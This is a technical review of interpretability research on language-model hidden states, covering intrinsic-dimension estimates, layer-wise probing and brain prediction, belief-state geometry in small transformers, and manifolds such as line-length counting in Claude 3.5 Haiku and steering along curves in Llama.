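The true dimension describes how quickly the share of points within a distance r of a given point shrinks as r approaches zero. Suppose a layer never stretches the distance between two points by more than a factor K. Every point within r of a given point then lands within K·r of that point's image, so the neighbourhood of the image is at least as crowded, apart from a constant factor that doesn't affect the dimension. The dimension can therefore fall but never rise. If the layer has an inverse with the same property, the dimension can't fall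 either. Nearly all the components of neural networks limit stretching in this way, so a measured rise can't be a rise in true dimension.

In language models, the true dimension of the set of hidden states is zero at every layer, because the finitely many prompts of a given length produce finitely many hidden states, and a finite set of points has dimension zero. Any estimate above zero describes how the points are arranged at some larger scale, much as a sheet of paper is two-dimensional unless one looks closely enough to see atoms.

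Schulte and Rügamer's argument about rising dimension doesn't apply directly to last-token vectors, because a layer computes the last token's new vector from the vectors at all positions. Before the first layer, the last token's vector contains only the token and perhaps its position, so these vectors could vary in more ways after attention has added context. This may explain some of the early rise in dimension, but shuffled text has just as many earlier words, and its dimension stays low.

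Even a linear map with an exact inverse can change the estimated intrinsic dimension. Suppose that 10,000 points lie on a flat strip 100 units long and 0.001 wide. Neighboring points are about 0.01 apart along the strip, ten times its width, so TwoNN estimates a dimension of about 1. Multiplying the coordinate across the strip by 100,000 turns the strip into a square, and the estimate rises to about 2. The true dimension is 2 in both cases. Each coordinate also keeps the same information, so a probe that uses only the position along the strip works equally well before and after.

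Two layers with different estimates could therefore have the same information, the same features and even the same coordinates. A difference only rules out that one layer's cloud of points is a rotated, shifted or uniformly resized copy of the other's, since those changes preserve the ratios of distances. The estimates might differ just because a layer adds noise, curves the cloud, or flattens some directions until they are narrower than the gaps between points. Equal estimates wouldn't show that two layers are alike either, because many different shapes have the same dimension.

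To find out what drives the estimates, Schulte and Rügamer measured distances between last-token vectors in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B, using 10,000 Wikipedia prompts. In the early layers, the distances to near and far neighbours grew by similar amounts, which pushed the ratios towards 1, as adding 1 to every distance did in the table of four points. The vectors also got longer, but that alone can't explain the change in the ratios, because stretching the whole cloud evenly would preserve them.

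They then looked at how the cloud's variation is divided among directions. If p(1), p(2) and so on are the shares of the total along independent directions, the entropy is

S = −(p(1) · ln p(1) + p(2) · ln p(2) + …)

and e^S is roughly the number of directions in use. Four equal shares give exactly 4. Shares of 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% give about 1.2, although all four directions still exist. Across layers, this entropy rose and fell almost in step with the estimated dimension.

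The estimates therefore seem to show how widely the differences between prompts spread across directions, at the scale of the sample. This is a real property of the cloud, though not its true dimension. It changes with training and word order, but Cheng and colleagues found that it hardly changed when they halved or doubled the number of neighbours.

### Middle layers on embedding tasks

Many applications sort, group or search documents by turning each text into one vector, called an embedding, which they usually take from the last layer. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) tested every layer on 32 classification, clustering and reranking tasks. The models included Pythia, Llama 3, BERT and Mamba, which is a recurrent model rather than a transformer. In nearly every task, an intermediate layer beat the last one. The average advantage ranged from 2% to 16%, and the best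 layer was often near the middle.

To explain this, they used three kinds of measure:

- *Entropy*, calculated with the formula above. Low entropy means that a few directions account for most of the variation.
- *Curvature*, which treats the vectors of successive tokens as a path and takes the average angle between one step and the next. A straight path scores zero.
- *Invariance*, which tests whether two copies of a text with small errors, such as swapped letters, stay closer to each other than to other texts. They used three scores for this, called InfoNCE, LiDAR and DiME.

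Skean and colleagues found that entropy fell sharply in Pythia's middle layers. They measured the spread of the tokens within one text, whereas the peak that Schulte and Rügamer found concerns the last tokens of different texts. Both results can be true of the same model, even though they seem to conflict, because the tokens of each text could gather around a few shared directions while the texts themselves move apart. The fall might also come from a few unusual tokens. The formula doesn't correct for vector length, so a single very long vector could account for most of the total variation even if the other tokens had not moved closer together.

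All these measures were strongly related to the task scores across the layers of Pythia 410M, with DiME the most strongly related. This is weaker evidence than it sounds because the model has only a couple of dozen layers, and curves that change smoothly with depth are often related even if neither affects the other.

Skean and colleagues attribute the compression in the middle layers to training a model to predict what comes next. BERT, which sees text on both sides, had a much smaller dip. Four image transformers with other training objectives had no middle peak in accuracy, while a fifth, AIM, which predicts image patches in order, had both the dip and the peak. But Mamba also predicts the next token and had flatter curves than Pythia, so the training objective may matter but can't be the only cause.

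Later results suggest that the place *within* a layer matters as much as the layer itself. Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, trained over 54,000 linear classifiers on nine language models, using 24 tasks in 31 languages. At each layer, they read the residual stream and seven intermediate results. The best intermediate result was usually the input to the MLP, which is Norm(h(l) + a) in the notation of the first section. Average accuracy for four of the models was:

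| Model | Residual stream, last layer | Residual stream, 60% depth | MLP input, 60% depth | Best place found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 1B | 56.6% | 55.5% | 58.6% | 58.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 59.9% | 61.3% | 62.3% | 62.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 57.6% | 58.3% | 61.1% | 61.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 61.5% | 62.6% | 64.2% | 64.3% |

When Odonnat and colleagues used the residual stream, moving from the last layer to 60% depth changed accuracy by between −1.1 and +1.3 points across all nine models. Using the MLP input at 60% depth added 2.0 to 3.5 points. The MLP input is mostly a rescaled copy of the stream, so it is unlikely to contain much more information. Rescaling gives the token vectors similar lengths before averaging, which may stop a few long vectors from dominating the result.

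The gain from using the middle of the residual stream is also much smaller here than the largest gains Skean and colleagues found. They chose the best layer for each case, and their tasks included clustering, which depends on distances between whole vectors. A trained classifier can partly correct for a badly scaled vector by adjusting its weights, but clustering can't.

### Predicting brain activity

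Middle layers are also the best at predicting how people's brains respond to language. In *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models* (Cheng and Antonello, 2024), layers with higher intrinsic dimension tended to give better predictions. Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello (2026) repeated the comparison with six language models and three speech models in *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models*. They used brain scans of three people who each listened to about 20 hours of podcasts, and recordings from electrodes on the brains of nine people during a 30-minute podcast. For each layer, they fitted a linear map from its hidden states to the brain signals and tested it on new recordings.

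In the language models, the layer that best predicted brain activity was at 40 to 70% depth. Next-token prediction, measured at each layer with a tuned lens, improved all the way to the last layer, so it can't explain why the middle layers best predicted brain activity. Across the language models' layers, the rank correlation between dimension and accuracy in predicting brain activity was 0.88 for the scans and 0.83 for the electrodes. The correlation was less consistent in the speech models, and in one of them it was slightly negative for the scans.

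They then trained models further to predict brain activity directly, which raised both the dimension of the hidden states and the amount of information about meaning in them. They describe this result as causal, but it shows only that training for brain prediction raises the dimension, not that raising the dimension would improve brain prediction. A richer representation of meaning could explain both the higher dimension and the better prediction, which is close to their own interpretation.

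### Why the best layer varies

In all these results, the best layers are somewhere in the middle, but the best depth varies widely. Even with the same classifier and tasks, Odonnat and colleagues found it about 70% of the way through Qwen3 models and about 50% of the way through Llama 3 and Gemma 3.

The best layer also depends on the task. The last layer is best for predicting the next token because training optimises it for that, while a task such as sorting reviews by sentiment may depend on information that is weaker in the last layers. In image models, Odonnat and colleagues found that the best layer moved earlier as they corrupted the test images more heavily. When they trained a model further on the new task, accuracy instead rose steadily towards the last layer. The advantage of the middle layers therefore depends partly on how far the new task is from the one the model learned.

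For some tasks, the hidden states are less useful than the model's output. In *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) tried to predict whether an answer was correct from the hidden states of 12 models. They averaged the vectors for correct answers and for incorrect answers to 50 questions, and used the difference between the two averages as a direction. This direction scored 3.4 to 26 points lower than the output for every model on all three knowledge tests.

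On a fourth test, TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, the direction beat the output in 11 of 12 models, by up to 41.3 points. It worked nearly as well when Armstrong and colleagues derived it from the answers alone. It was nearly at right angles to the directions from the other tests, so "correctness" was not a single feature even within one model.

The best layer also depends on how the token vectors are combined into a single vector. Even at the bottom of the model, an average over all tokens contains a rough list of the text's words, which may be enough to identify its topic. The last token's vector contains no information about the earlier words until attention has brought it in, so the same classifier would need a higher layer. Near the top, the last token's vector has to help predict one next word, while an average combines the vectors behind many such predictions. Odonnat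 and colleagues and Valeriani and colleagues averaged, whereas both brain studies with language models and the peak in dimension concern individual tokens. Similar percentages of depth in these studies therefore don't mean they found the same representation.

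## Belief states in small transformers: one layer or all layers together

Nobody can say exactly what a perfect reader of ordinary text would know after each word, so researchers have no correct answer to look for in a layer. They can instead train a small transformer on sequences from an artificial source whose rules they know, calculate what an ideal observer of the source would believe at every step, and search the hidden states for those beliefs. They found the beliefs in the last layer for one such source, but for another they found them only by joining the hidden states of all the layers.

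### The beliefs of an ideal observer

These sources are *hidden Markov processes*. Each has a few hidden states. At each step, the process emits a token and either moves to a new state or stays in the same one, with probabilities that depend only on its current state. The observer knows these probabilities and sees the tokens but not the states. The observer's *belief state* is a list of probabilities, one for each hidden state.

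Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, write out how the belief changes with each token. Let T(x) be a matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that the process, starting in state i, emits token x and moves to state j. If b is the current belief, written as a row of numbers, then after token x it becomes

b′ = b · T(x) / (sum of the entries of b · T(x))

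The divisor is the probability that the observer gave to x beforehand. Dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to one.

Their main example, the Mess3 process, has three hidden states and three tokens, A, B and C. At each step it stays in its state with probability 0.9 or moves to each of the others with probability 0.05. It then emits the new state's own token with probability 0.85 and each of the other two with probability 0.075. An observer who has seen no tokens gives each state a probability of one third. After an A, the belief is (0.85, 0.075, 0.075). If a B follows, it becomes (0.36, 0.59, 0.05), because the state may have changed or the A state may have emitted a B.

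A belief over three states is a point in a triangle, with certainty about one state at each corner. Each token applies a fixed map that squeezes the whole triangle into a smaller one near that token's corner. Repeating the three maps in every possible order gives small copies inside larger copies, so the reachable beliefs form a fractal. The process alone determines this pattern, before anyone trains a model. The belief states and the moves between them make up what is called the *mixed-state presentation* of the process. (Infinitely many hidden Markov models can generate the same sequences, but Shai and colleagues expect the geometry to follow the smallest one.)

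A belief state contains less information than the sufficient states discussed earlier. Many sequences can lead to the same belief, and the observer can forget which one occurred and still predict the source just as well. A transformer doesn't have to discard this information, so it is an empirical question whether its hidden states are arranged by belief.

### Mess3: a fractal in the last layer

Shai and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer, with 64-dimensional hidden states and a ten-token context, to predict the next token of Mess3. They then fitted a linear map from the hidden state after the last layer to the correct belief. The map identified a two-dimensional subspace in which the hidden states formed the predicted fractal, with a mean squared error of about 0.0004.

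Several checks support this. The fractal appeared gradually during training, so it doesn't come from the architecture alone. A map fitted to 20% of the data worked about as well on the remaining 80%. When Shai and colleagues shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the fitted map sent every input to the middle of the triangle, so the regression can't produce a fractal from just any set of 64-dimensional vectors.

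It is less surprising that the beliefs are in the last layer, because in Mess3 they follow from the next-token probabilities. With the numbers above,

probability that the next token is A = 0.114 + 0.659 × (belief in A's state)

and likewise for B and C. A model that predicts the next token well must therefore have the belief in some form just before the unembedding. The new finding is that the form is linear. This wasn't guaranteed, because the unembedding's scores correspond to logarithms of probabilities. The beliefs were also easy to extract from individual layers before the last. Since Shai and colleagues fitted a separate map for each layer, this shows that the layers share a feature but not that they share coordinates.

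### RRXOR: the same next bit, different futures

In the second process, Random–Random–XOR (RRXOR), the next-token probabilities don't determine the belief. The process repeatedly emits two random bits and then their XOR, which is 0 if the bits match and 1 if they differ. It has five hidden states: the start of a triple, a first bit of 0, a first bit of 1, an XOR of 0 due next, and an XOR of 1 due next.

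Suppose that the observer has worked out where the triples begin.

| What the observer knows | Next bit | Next two bits |
|---|---|---|
| A new triple is about to begin | 0 or 1, equally likely | 00, 01, 10 or 11 |
| The first bit was 0 | 0 or 1, equally likely | 00 or 11 |
| The first bit was 1 | 0 or 1, equally likely | 01 or 10 |

All three situations give the same prediction for the next bit but different predictions for the next two bits together. An observer who doesn't know where the triples begin can also change beliefs without changing the prediction for the next bit. After a single 0, the probability that the process has just emitted a first bit of 0 rises from 1/6 to 1/3, and the probability of a first bit of 1 falls from 1/6 to zero, but the next bit is still 50/50. The process has 36 belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next bit.

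The last layer does not have to keep such beliefs distinct. Its output is used only to predict the next token at its own position, because no layer computes keys or values from it. The last layer's output can therefore be the same for a first bit of 0 and a first bit of 1, provided that lower layers keep them distinct for use one token later.

This is roughly what Shai and colleagues found. In a transformer trained on RRXOR, they could not recover the belief geometry with a linear map from the last layer or any other single layer. The argument about the last layer doesn't explain the failure at the other layers. But when they joined the hidden states of all the layers into one vector, a linear map recovered the geometry well.

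They then compared the distances between pairs of beliefs in the recovered geometry with the distances between the correct beliefs, and got an R² of 0.95 (where 1 is a perfect match). The distances between next-token predictions gave only 0.31, so the recovered geometry contains information about later tokens as well as the next one. But the 0.95 adds little to the original result, because the regression was fitted to reproduce the correct beliefs, and whenever it succeeds the distances will match too.

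### Is the joined vector a fair test?

A regression on a single layer has 65 adjustable weights for each output, one for each of the layer's 64 numbers plus a constant, while a regression on all four layers together has 257. There are only 62 different strings of up to five bits, and 254 of up to seven. In principle, then, the single-layer regression could fit the beliefs at the first five of the ten positions exactly, whatever the model had learned, and the four-layer regression could do so for the first seven. Real hidden states may not vary in enough directions for that, but the comparison still favors the four-layer regression.

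Testing the map on sequences it wasn't fitted to would deal with this problem. Shai and colleagues report this test and the shuffled control for Mess3, but neither for RRXOR. However, they show that the error for RRXOR fell as the model's predictions improved during training. This is some evidence against overfitting, because the amount of data and the number of weights presumably stayed the same throughout.

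Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025) ran better controls for joined layers in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*. They trained four-layer transformers with hidden states of 64 numbers on Mess3 and on three processes that no finite hidden Markov model can generate. The best small descriptions of these three processes use the mathematics of quantum theory or a generalisation of it, although the transformers run on ordinary computers. The joined layers of the trained models gave the correct geometry each time, while those of untrained models gave a poor fit, so joining layers doesn't automatically produce belief geometry.

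Riechers and colleagues did not test RRXOR. The closest process they tested, FRDN, has only two tokens. An ideal predictor needs three numbers to describe its belief about FRDN but only one to predict the next token, so here too the joined layers contained more than the next-token prediction. They used tenfold cross-validation to choose the regression's regularization strength, but then fitted the final map to all the data. They compared layers only for a process called Bloch Walk, and the pattern looks different from the one for RRXOR. The error fell steadily with depth and was already low in the later layers, although the joined vector had the lowest error.

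Even if the RRXOR result survived a held-out test, it wouldn't show that the single layers lack the information. A hidden state almost surely determines the prompt, and the prompt determines the belief. A linear map can miss information that is present, and XOR is the standard example. If a layer stores the last two bits as coordinates, their XOR is 0 at (0, 0) and (1, 1) and 1 at (0, 1) and (1, 0). The best linear fit gives one half at all four points, just as it would if the layer contained no information about the bits, while a small neural network could extract the XOR perfectly.

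The joined vector may help because each layer adds its output to the residual stream. A linear map can subtract one layer's hidden state from the next layer's, which leaves exactly what the later layer added. A regression on all the layers can therefore weight each layer's contribution separately, including anything a later layer cancelled, while a regression on one layer has only the running total. For example, an early layer might hold the first bit in readable form, and a later one might compute the XOR and overwrite the first bit. Each layer would then provide part of the belief, and recovering the full geometry would require both. Nobody has shown that the RRXOR model works this way.

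A transformer doesn't have to keep the whole belief in one column either. A recurrent network that predicts as well as possible must have everything relevant to the future in its current state. Shai and colleagues suggest that a transformer must likewise have it somewhere across the layers at each position, but call the implication for transformers "much less obvious". A transformer can recompute information from earlier positions, so their suggestion seems to be a hypothesis about what training produces rather than a requirement. They also mention a transformer with hand-chosen weights that solves RRXOR perfectly without a linear belief geometry. They didn't test whether their own models use the geometry to make predictions.

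### A different fractal halfway through a layer

The update rule is hard for a transformer to follow because each belief depends on the one before it. An attention head takes its weighted sum over all positions at once, so it can't work through the tokens in order. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) studied how a single-layer transformer gets around this problem on Mess3.

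They looked at the residual stream after attention but before the MLP, and again after the MLP. They mostly plotted the hidden states along the directions in which those states vary most, rather than fitting a map to the correct beliefs. This is a stricter test than regression because it doesn't use the correct beliefs. The final hidden states formed the belief fractal, while the intermediate ones formed a different fractal.

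Piotrowski and colleagues explain the intermediate fractal with a *constrained belief update*, in which every token contributes separately:

constrained belief = starting belief + sum over all tokens of [belief about the current state given that token alone − starting belief]

In Mess3, a token's contribution is multiplied by 1 − 3x for each step further into the past, where x is the probability of moving to a particular other state. The table compares the two rules when x = 0.15 and each state emits its own token 60% of the time.

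| Tokens so far | Exact belief | Constrained belief |
|---|---|---|
| A | (0.60, 0.20, 0.20) | (0.60, 0.20, 0.20) |
| A, B | (0.32, 0.51, 0.17) | (0.35, 0.53, 0.13) |
| A, A | (0.73, 0.13, 0.13) | (0.75, 0.13, 0.13) |
| A, A, A | (0.79, 0.11, 0.11) | (0.83, 0.09, 0.09) |
| A long run of A | (0.82, 0.09, 0.09) | (0.93, 0.04, 0.04) |

The constrained rule produces overconfident beliefs after a run of the same token. If the observer already expects an A, another A should change the belief only slightly, but the constrained rule counts each A as if it were the first. The MLP then corrects this one position at a time, transforming the intermediate fractal into the right shape.

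The trained model matched the theory in detail. With x = 0.15, its attention to a token n steps back was close to 0.55^n and hardly depended on what the token was. When x is above 1/3, the factor 1 − 3x is negative, so contributions from successive tokens must alternate in sign. Attention weights can't be negative, so the theory predicts that a single head will fail, and a model with one head did learn an incomplete geometry and predict worse. Adding a second head, which wrote in the opposite direction, solved the problem. This is good evidence that the equation describes how the model computes the belief, at least for part of the Mess3 family. The intermediate fractal matched the prediction best when states emitted their own token 20 to 60% of the time, and gradually departed from it outside that range.

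So the geometry can change within a single layer. The two fractals probably carry much the same information, since separate regions stayed separate, but no rotation or other linear map turns one into the other. For the same sequence of tokens, the activations represent a rough estimate of the belief before the MLP and a near-exact belief after it. In the ICML conference version of the paper, Piotrowski and colleagues add that in models with several layers, the first attention layer makes the rough estimate and later layers refine it. For Mess3, at least, this resembles the iterative refinement that the tuned lens suggested, but here the ideal belief is known in advance.

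### Several hidden processes at once

Real text presumably depends on many hidden variables, such as the topic, the speaker and the position in a sentence. A full belief state would need a probability for every combination of their values, and as variables are added it soon becomes impossible to store. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) tested whether a transformer instead stores a separate belief about each variable.

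They ran five processes side by side, three versions of Mess3 and two of Bloch Walk, and merged their outputs into single tokens. They gave each of the 432 possible combinations an arbitrary number, so nothing in a token showed that it had five parts. The belief for each process consists of three numbers that must add up to one, so two are enough to specify it. A joint belief therefore takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while five separate beliefs take 5 × 2 = 10. If the processes are independent, the separate beliefs contain the same information as the joint belief, because multiplying them produces it.

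After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the hidden states after the last of four layers. A joint belief would have needed 135. The model's hidden states had only 120 numbers, which left little room for a joint belief, but models with 480 numbers gave similar results. Shai and colleagues found each process's subspace by varying that process while keeping the others fixed. The five subspaces were nearly at right angles to each other.

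The models also learned separate beliefs first even when these made their predictions less accurate. In another experiment, Shai and colleagues replaced a share of the tokens with random ones. The observer can't tell which tokens are genuine, and this uncertainty links the beliefs about the five processes, so the best predictions require more than separate beliefs. At every noise level, the models' representations first shrank to about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps. With more noise, the representations later expanded to include the links as well.

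The model separated the five processes before the first layer. Its learned token embeddings varied in about 12 dimensions, the number that five separate sets of outputs require, and grouped the tokens by their hidden parts. The final hidden state also kept the processes apart, but it describes beliefs based on the whole sequence, whereas the embedding describes only the current token. The subspace measurements come only from the last layer, so they don't show whether a process keeps the same subspace in every layer.

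These experiments also leave the RRXOR problem open. For each of the five processes, as in Mess3, the belief and the prediction of that process's next output determine each other, so it was reasonable to look for the belief in the last layer. A mixture that included RRXOR would show whether a model can keep a process in its own subspace when the belief about that process is spread over several layers.

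### A hidden variable in readable text

*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) used data closer to language than sequences of three or four symbols. Jerpelea added a hidden variable to text written by Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, by choosing eight unrelated features inside Gemma and strengthening one at each token. A hidden Markov process arranged as a ring determined which one. The feature stayed the same 95% of the time and otherwise changed to one of its two neighbours. The text still looked fairly ordinary, and an ideal observer with access to Gemma could calculate the belief about the hidden variable at every token.

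A new 12-layer model with 110 million parameters then learned from this text alone. Jerpelea fitted a linear map at each layer on 4,000 documents the model had not seen, and tested it on 1,000 more. The map from the best single layer had an R² of 0.49 and identified the active feature 57.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% for the ideal observer.

Most of that score doesn't depend on knowing the ring. A second model, trained on text in which the variable could jump to any of the other seven features, still scored 0.41 on the ring text. It could recognise the current feature from the words, but its training text had no ring order to learn. Before the first switch in a document, where knowledge of the ring can't help, the two models did equally well. The 0.08 difference between their scores is therefore modest but credible evidence that the first model updates its belief using the rules of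 the process.

Jerpelea also looked at how the model arranges the eight features, as distinct from its beliefs about which one is active. In layers 9 to 11, the average hidden states for the eight features lay on a ring in the right order. The ring could be an artifact, because hidden states just after a switch still contain traces of the previous feature, which is always a neighbour. When Jerpelea used only text from before the first switch, the ring disappeared from the two main directions of variation. A search across all directions still found a circular pattern at layer 11 that explained 38% of the differences between the averages, and the true order fitted better than any of the other 2,519 possible orders.

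Jerpelea tested each layer separately, so we don't know whether the layers together would have given a better estimate than 0.49. The gap between the model and the ideal observer could mean that the belief is spread across layers, that no linear map can extract all of it, or that a small model without access to Gemma never learned to track the variable that well. A regression on all the layers would be a fairer test here than it was for RRXOR because of the held-out documents.

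In a large model trained on real text, nobody knows the hidden process, so researchers have to search for triangles and their higher-dimensional equivalents without knowing what the corners stand for. Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, found 13 candidates in Gemma 2 9B. A few ordinary features can together fill out a triangle even if the position inside it means nothing, so Levinson checked whether that position predicted more than any single feature did. It did near the corners for three of the candidates and in the interior for four, which Levinson describes as preliminary evidence.

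## Manifolds found in language models and the layers where they were measured

Even in a large model trained on real text, researchers can choose a quantity they can calculate, such as the number of characters in a line, and measure how the hidden states change with it. In several language models, the average hidden states for successive values of the quantity lie along a curve. Researchers often treat a position on such a manifold as the model's state. But each curve was measured at a particular layer or group of layers, and researchers have chosen these in very different ways.

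### Counting characters in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. The model has to estimate the current line's length in characters, compare it with the length of earlier lines, and determine whether the next word will fit. It has to learn all of these lengths because its input is only a sequence of token IDs.

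Gurnee and colleagues removed the line breaks from ordinary prose and inserted new ones at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, Haiku usually predicted the breaks correctly. The researchers then averaged Haiku's layer 2 hidden states for each character count from 1 to 150. The averages lay along a one-dimensional manifold, a twisting curve, and six directions accounted for 95% of the variation among them.

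A linear probe after layer 1 predicted the count with an R² of 0.985. Both a straight line and a curve that keeps moving forward along one direction can give this result. With the curve, the model can keep 150 values apart without the very long vectors that high counts would need on a straight line, or the 150 dimensions it would take to give each count a separate direction.

The curve also makes it easier to compare two numbers. Suppose that a count of i characters is a point on a circle at 2i degrees, and a line width of k is a point at 2k degrees. An attention head scores a query against a key by taking their inner product, and its matrices can rotate one of them first. If the head turns the count forward by 10 degrees, the score is

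score = cos(2° × (k − i − 5))

which is highest when exactly five characters are left. With a straight line, the head could only multiply the two numbers.

| Line width | Characters so far | Characters left | Score on the circle | Score on a straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 75 | 5 | 1.00 | 6,000 |
| 80 | 50 | 30 | 0.64 | 4,000 |
| 150 | 75 | 75 | −0.77 | 11,250 |

The straight-line score is highest for the line that is only half full, so it would not help detect the end of a line. Gurnee and colleagues found heads in Haiku that twist the real curves in much the same way as the circle in this example. These heads attend to the previous line break as the end of the line approaches, each with a different offset. One head gave similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters, but the sum of three heads' outputs separated all the values.

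The quantity that the manifold represents changes with depth. (Gurnee and colleagues number the layers from 0.)

| Location | Quantity | Geometry |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 | Rough character count, with an R² of 0.93 from five heads | Each head writes along an almost straight line, and the sum is curved |
| Layers 0 and 1 | Better count, with an R² of 0.97 from eleven heads | The curve bends more sharply |
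| About a third of the way up | Characters remaining | A curve mostly in two dimensions |
| About 90% of the way up | Characters remaining and length of the next word | Two curves nearly at right angles |

The two curves are at right angles near the top of the model, so a plane can separate the cases where the next word fits from those where it doesn't. On real text, this plane predicted line breaks with an AUC of 0.91, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

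Gurnee and colleagues also tested the character count by patching. In three neighbouring early layers, they replaced the average vector for the true count with the average for another count. This changed whether Haiku broke the line, even when they altered only the six main directions. The early curve therefore has a causal role, which different curves take over in later layers. This is good evidence that the layers differ in both features and role, at least for this task.

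### Llama's beliefs about a list of numbers

In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.2 1B, a small 16-layer model, lists of whole numbers from 0 to 999. They drew the numbers from a normal distribution (a bell curve), and the model had to infer its mean μ and standard deviation σ. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched the true distribution.

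Hidden states were collected at the commas, where the model predicts the next number. As the mean rose from 300 to 700, with the standard deviation fixed at 100, the hidden states moved along a curve. As the standard deviation rose from 20 to 200, with the mean fixed at 500, they moved along a second curve roughly at right angles to the first.

Probes trained to choose between nine possible means were 87% accurate after the first layer and 99% accurate after the last, compared with 11% by chance. The first layer's high accuracy is unsurprising because a single attention step can average the earlier numbers. Sarfati and colleagues fitted a new probe at each layer, so, as with Mess3, the layers share a feature but may use different coordinates for it.

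To change the model's belief, they edited the last layer. The standard method adds part of the difference between two averages:

new hidden state = old hidden state + α · (average for 700 − average for 300)

Starting from a mean of 300, moving the hidden state along a straight path with α = 0.5 should give a distribution around 500 with the same spread. But the distribution had become much wider by the time its mean reached 500, so the straight path changed the model's belief about the spread as well as the mean. Moving the hidden state along a smooth curve through the average hidden states for intermediate means kept the spread close to 100.

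The task itself doesn't require the curve to bend at the last layer. Apart from terms that are the same for every number x, the logarithm of its probability is

μx/σ² − x²/(2σ²)

With σ fixed, this changes linearly with μ. If we ignore the final normalisation, a model that predicted exact normal distributions could therefore place all the means on a straight line, and the halfway point would give the right distribution. The widening must come from something specific to Llama, such as how it handles numbers far from the mean or the normalisation step.

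An independent reproduction, mostly at layer 15 (the last layer, counting from 0), found the same curves and the same advantage for steering along them. Sarfati and colleagues had also reported that the probes for different means used more directions with depth, then fewer at the last layer. But in the reproduction, this drop disappeared with a different method of fitting the probes, so it may be due more to the probes than to the last layer. The reproduction also got much lower values for some of the published figures for estimating one probe from its neighbours, even with the original code.

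Only the normalisation and the unembedding come after the last layer, so steering there can't show whether the model uses the curve in its earlier computation. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, ran a similar test at layer 28 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the model questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?", averaged the hidden states for each answer, and fitted one curve to those averages and another to the model's output probabilities.

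| Task | Correlation with output distances, along the curve | Correlation with output distances, straight line | Unnaturalness of outputs, curved steering | Unnaturalness of outputs, straight steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

The unnaturalness score measures how far the steered outputs were from those the model gives without steering. Steering along the curve from Monday to Thursday moved probability through Tuesday and Wednesday in order, while steering along the straight path made it jump between days that aren't next to each other. When Wurgaft and colleagues instead searched for hidden states that would produce a smooth sequence of outputs, the path they found was closer to the curve than to the straight line.

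This is stronger evidence than steering at the last layer alone, but layer 28 is still late. Wurgaft and colleagues note that editing a hidden state can change the output only if that state is on the causal path from input to output. In the same model, Haim and McNamee found that intervening on the last token's hidden state changed the answers to month questions mainly in the top third of the layers. Steering along a curve fitted to that token at layer 10 might therefore have had little effect.

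### Joining the layers or keeping only the last

In *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, Zeng and Wang (2026) first joined nearly all of a model's layers together instead of choosing one. They gave 11 Llama and Qwen2.5 models a task adapted from neuroscience. In each trial, the model sees a made-up word such as "baf", answers "left" or "right", and receives feedback. Occasionally, the correct answers for all the words switch sides without warning. A model that has learned that the answers switch together can reverse them all after one mistake. If it has learned each word separately, it has to relearn them one by one.

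Zeng and Wang counted a session as showing inference if the model beat chance on the next unfamiliar case after the first mistake. Only 16.2% of sessions met this criterion. They then looked for differences in the hidden states just before each answer. For every trial, they joined the hidden states from every layer except the embedding and the last layer into one vector. They excluded the last layer because it is closely tied to the output vocabulary.

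Their main measure is how accurately a linear classifier can recognise the context (which of the two sets of answers currently applies) in conditions it wasn't trained on. With the joined vector, accuracy was 9.0 percentage points higher in sessions with inference than in sessions without it. When they joined the layers within each third of the model separately, the difference was 15.5 points in the top third and weaker or inconsistent in the other two. They also tracked the measures layer by layer through the whole model.

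The joined vector was therefore a poor guide to where the difference lay, and it also made the difference look smaller. Zeng and Wang rescaled the joined vector as a whole, so layers whose hidden states had larger norms contributed more to it. This favours the later layers in models whose hidden states grow with depth. They avoided this problem in the layer-by-layer analysis by rescaling each layer separately.

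They also trained the models to make the hidden states more regular, so that the difference between the two contexts pointed the same way under all conditions. This raised the share of sessions with inference from 16.2% to 43.2%, although the training did not include predicting the next token. Applying the constraint to only some layers had different effects on accuracy in the first trial that required inference:

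| Layers with the constraint | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Lower third | 4.8 points (not statistically significant) |
| Middle third | 16.6 points |
| Top third | 20.6 points |
| All | 17.8 points |

This supports the idea that the geometry in later layers matters for inference, but the gains have two other possible explanations. The training used the true context and correct response to group the hidden states, so the model may have learned from those labels as well as from the geometric constraint. During training, a constraint on one layer can also change the layers below it but not those above, so some of the advantage of the top third could come from training more of the model.

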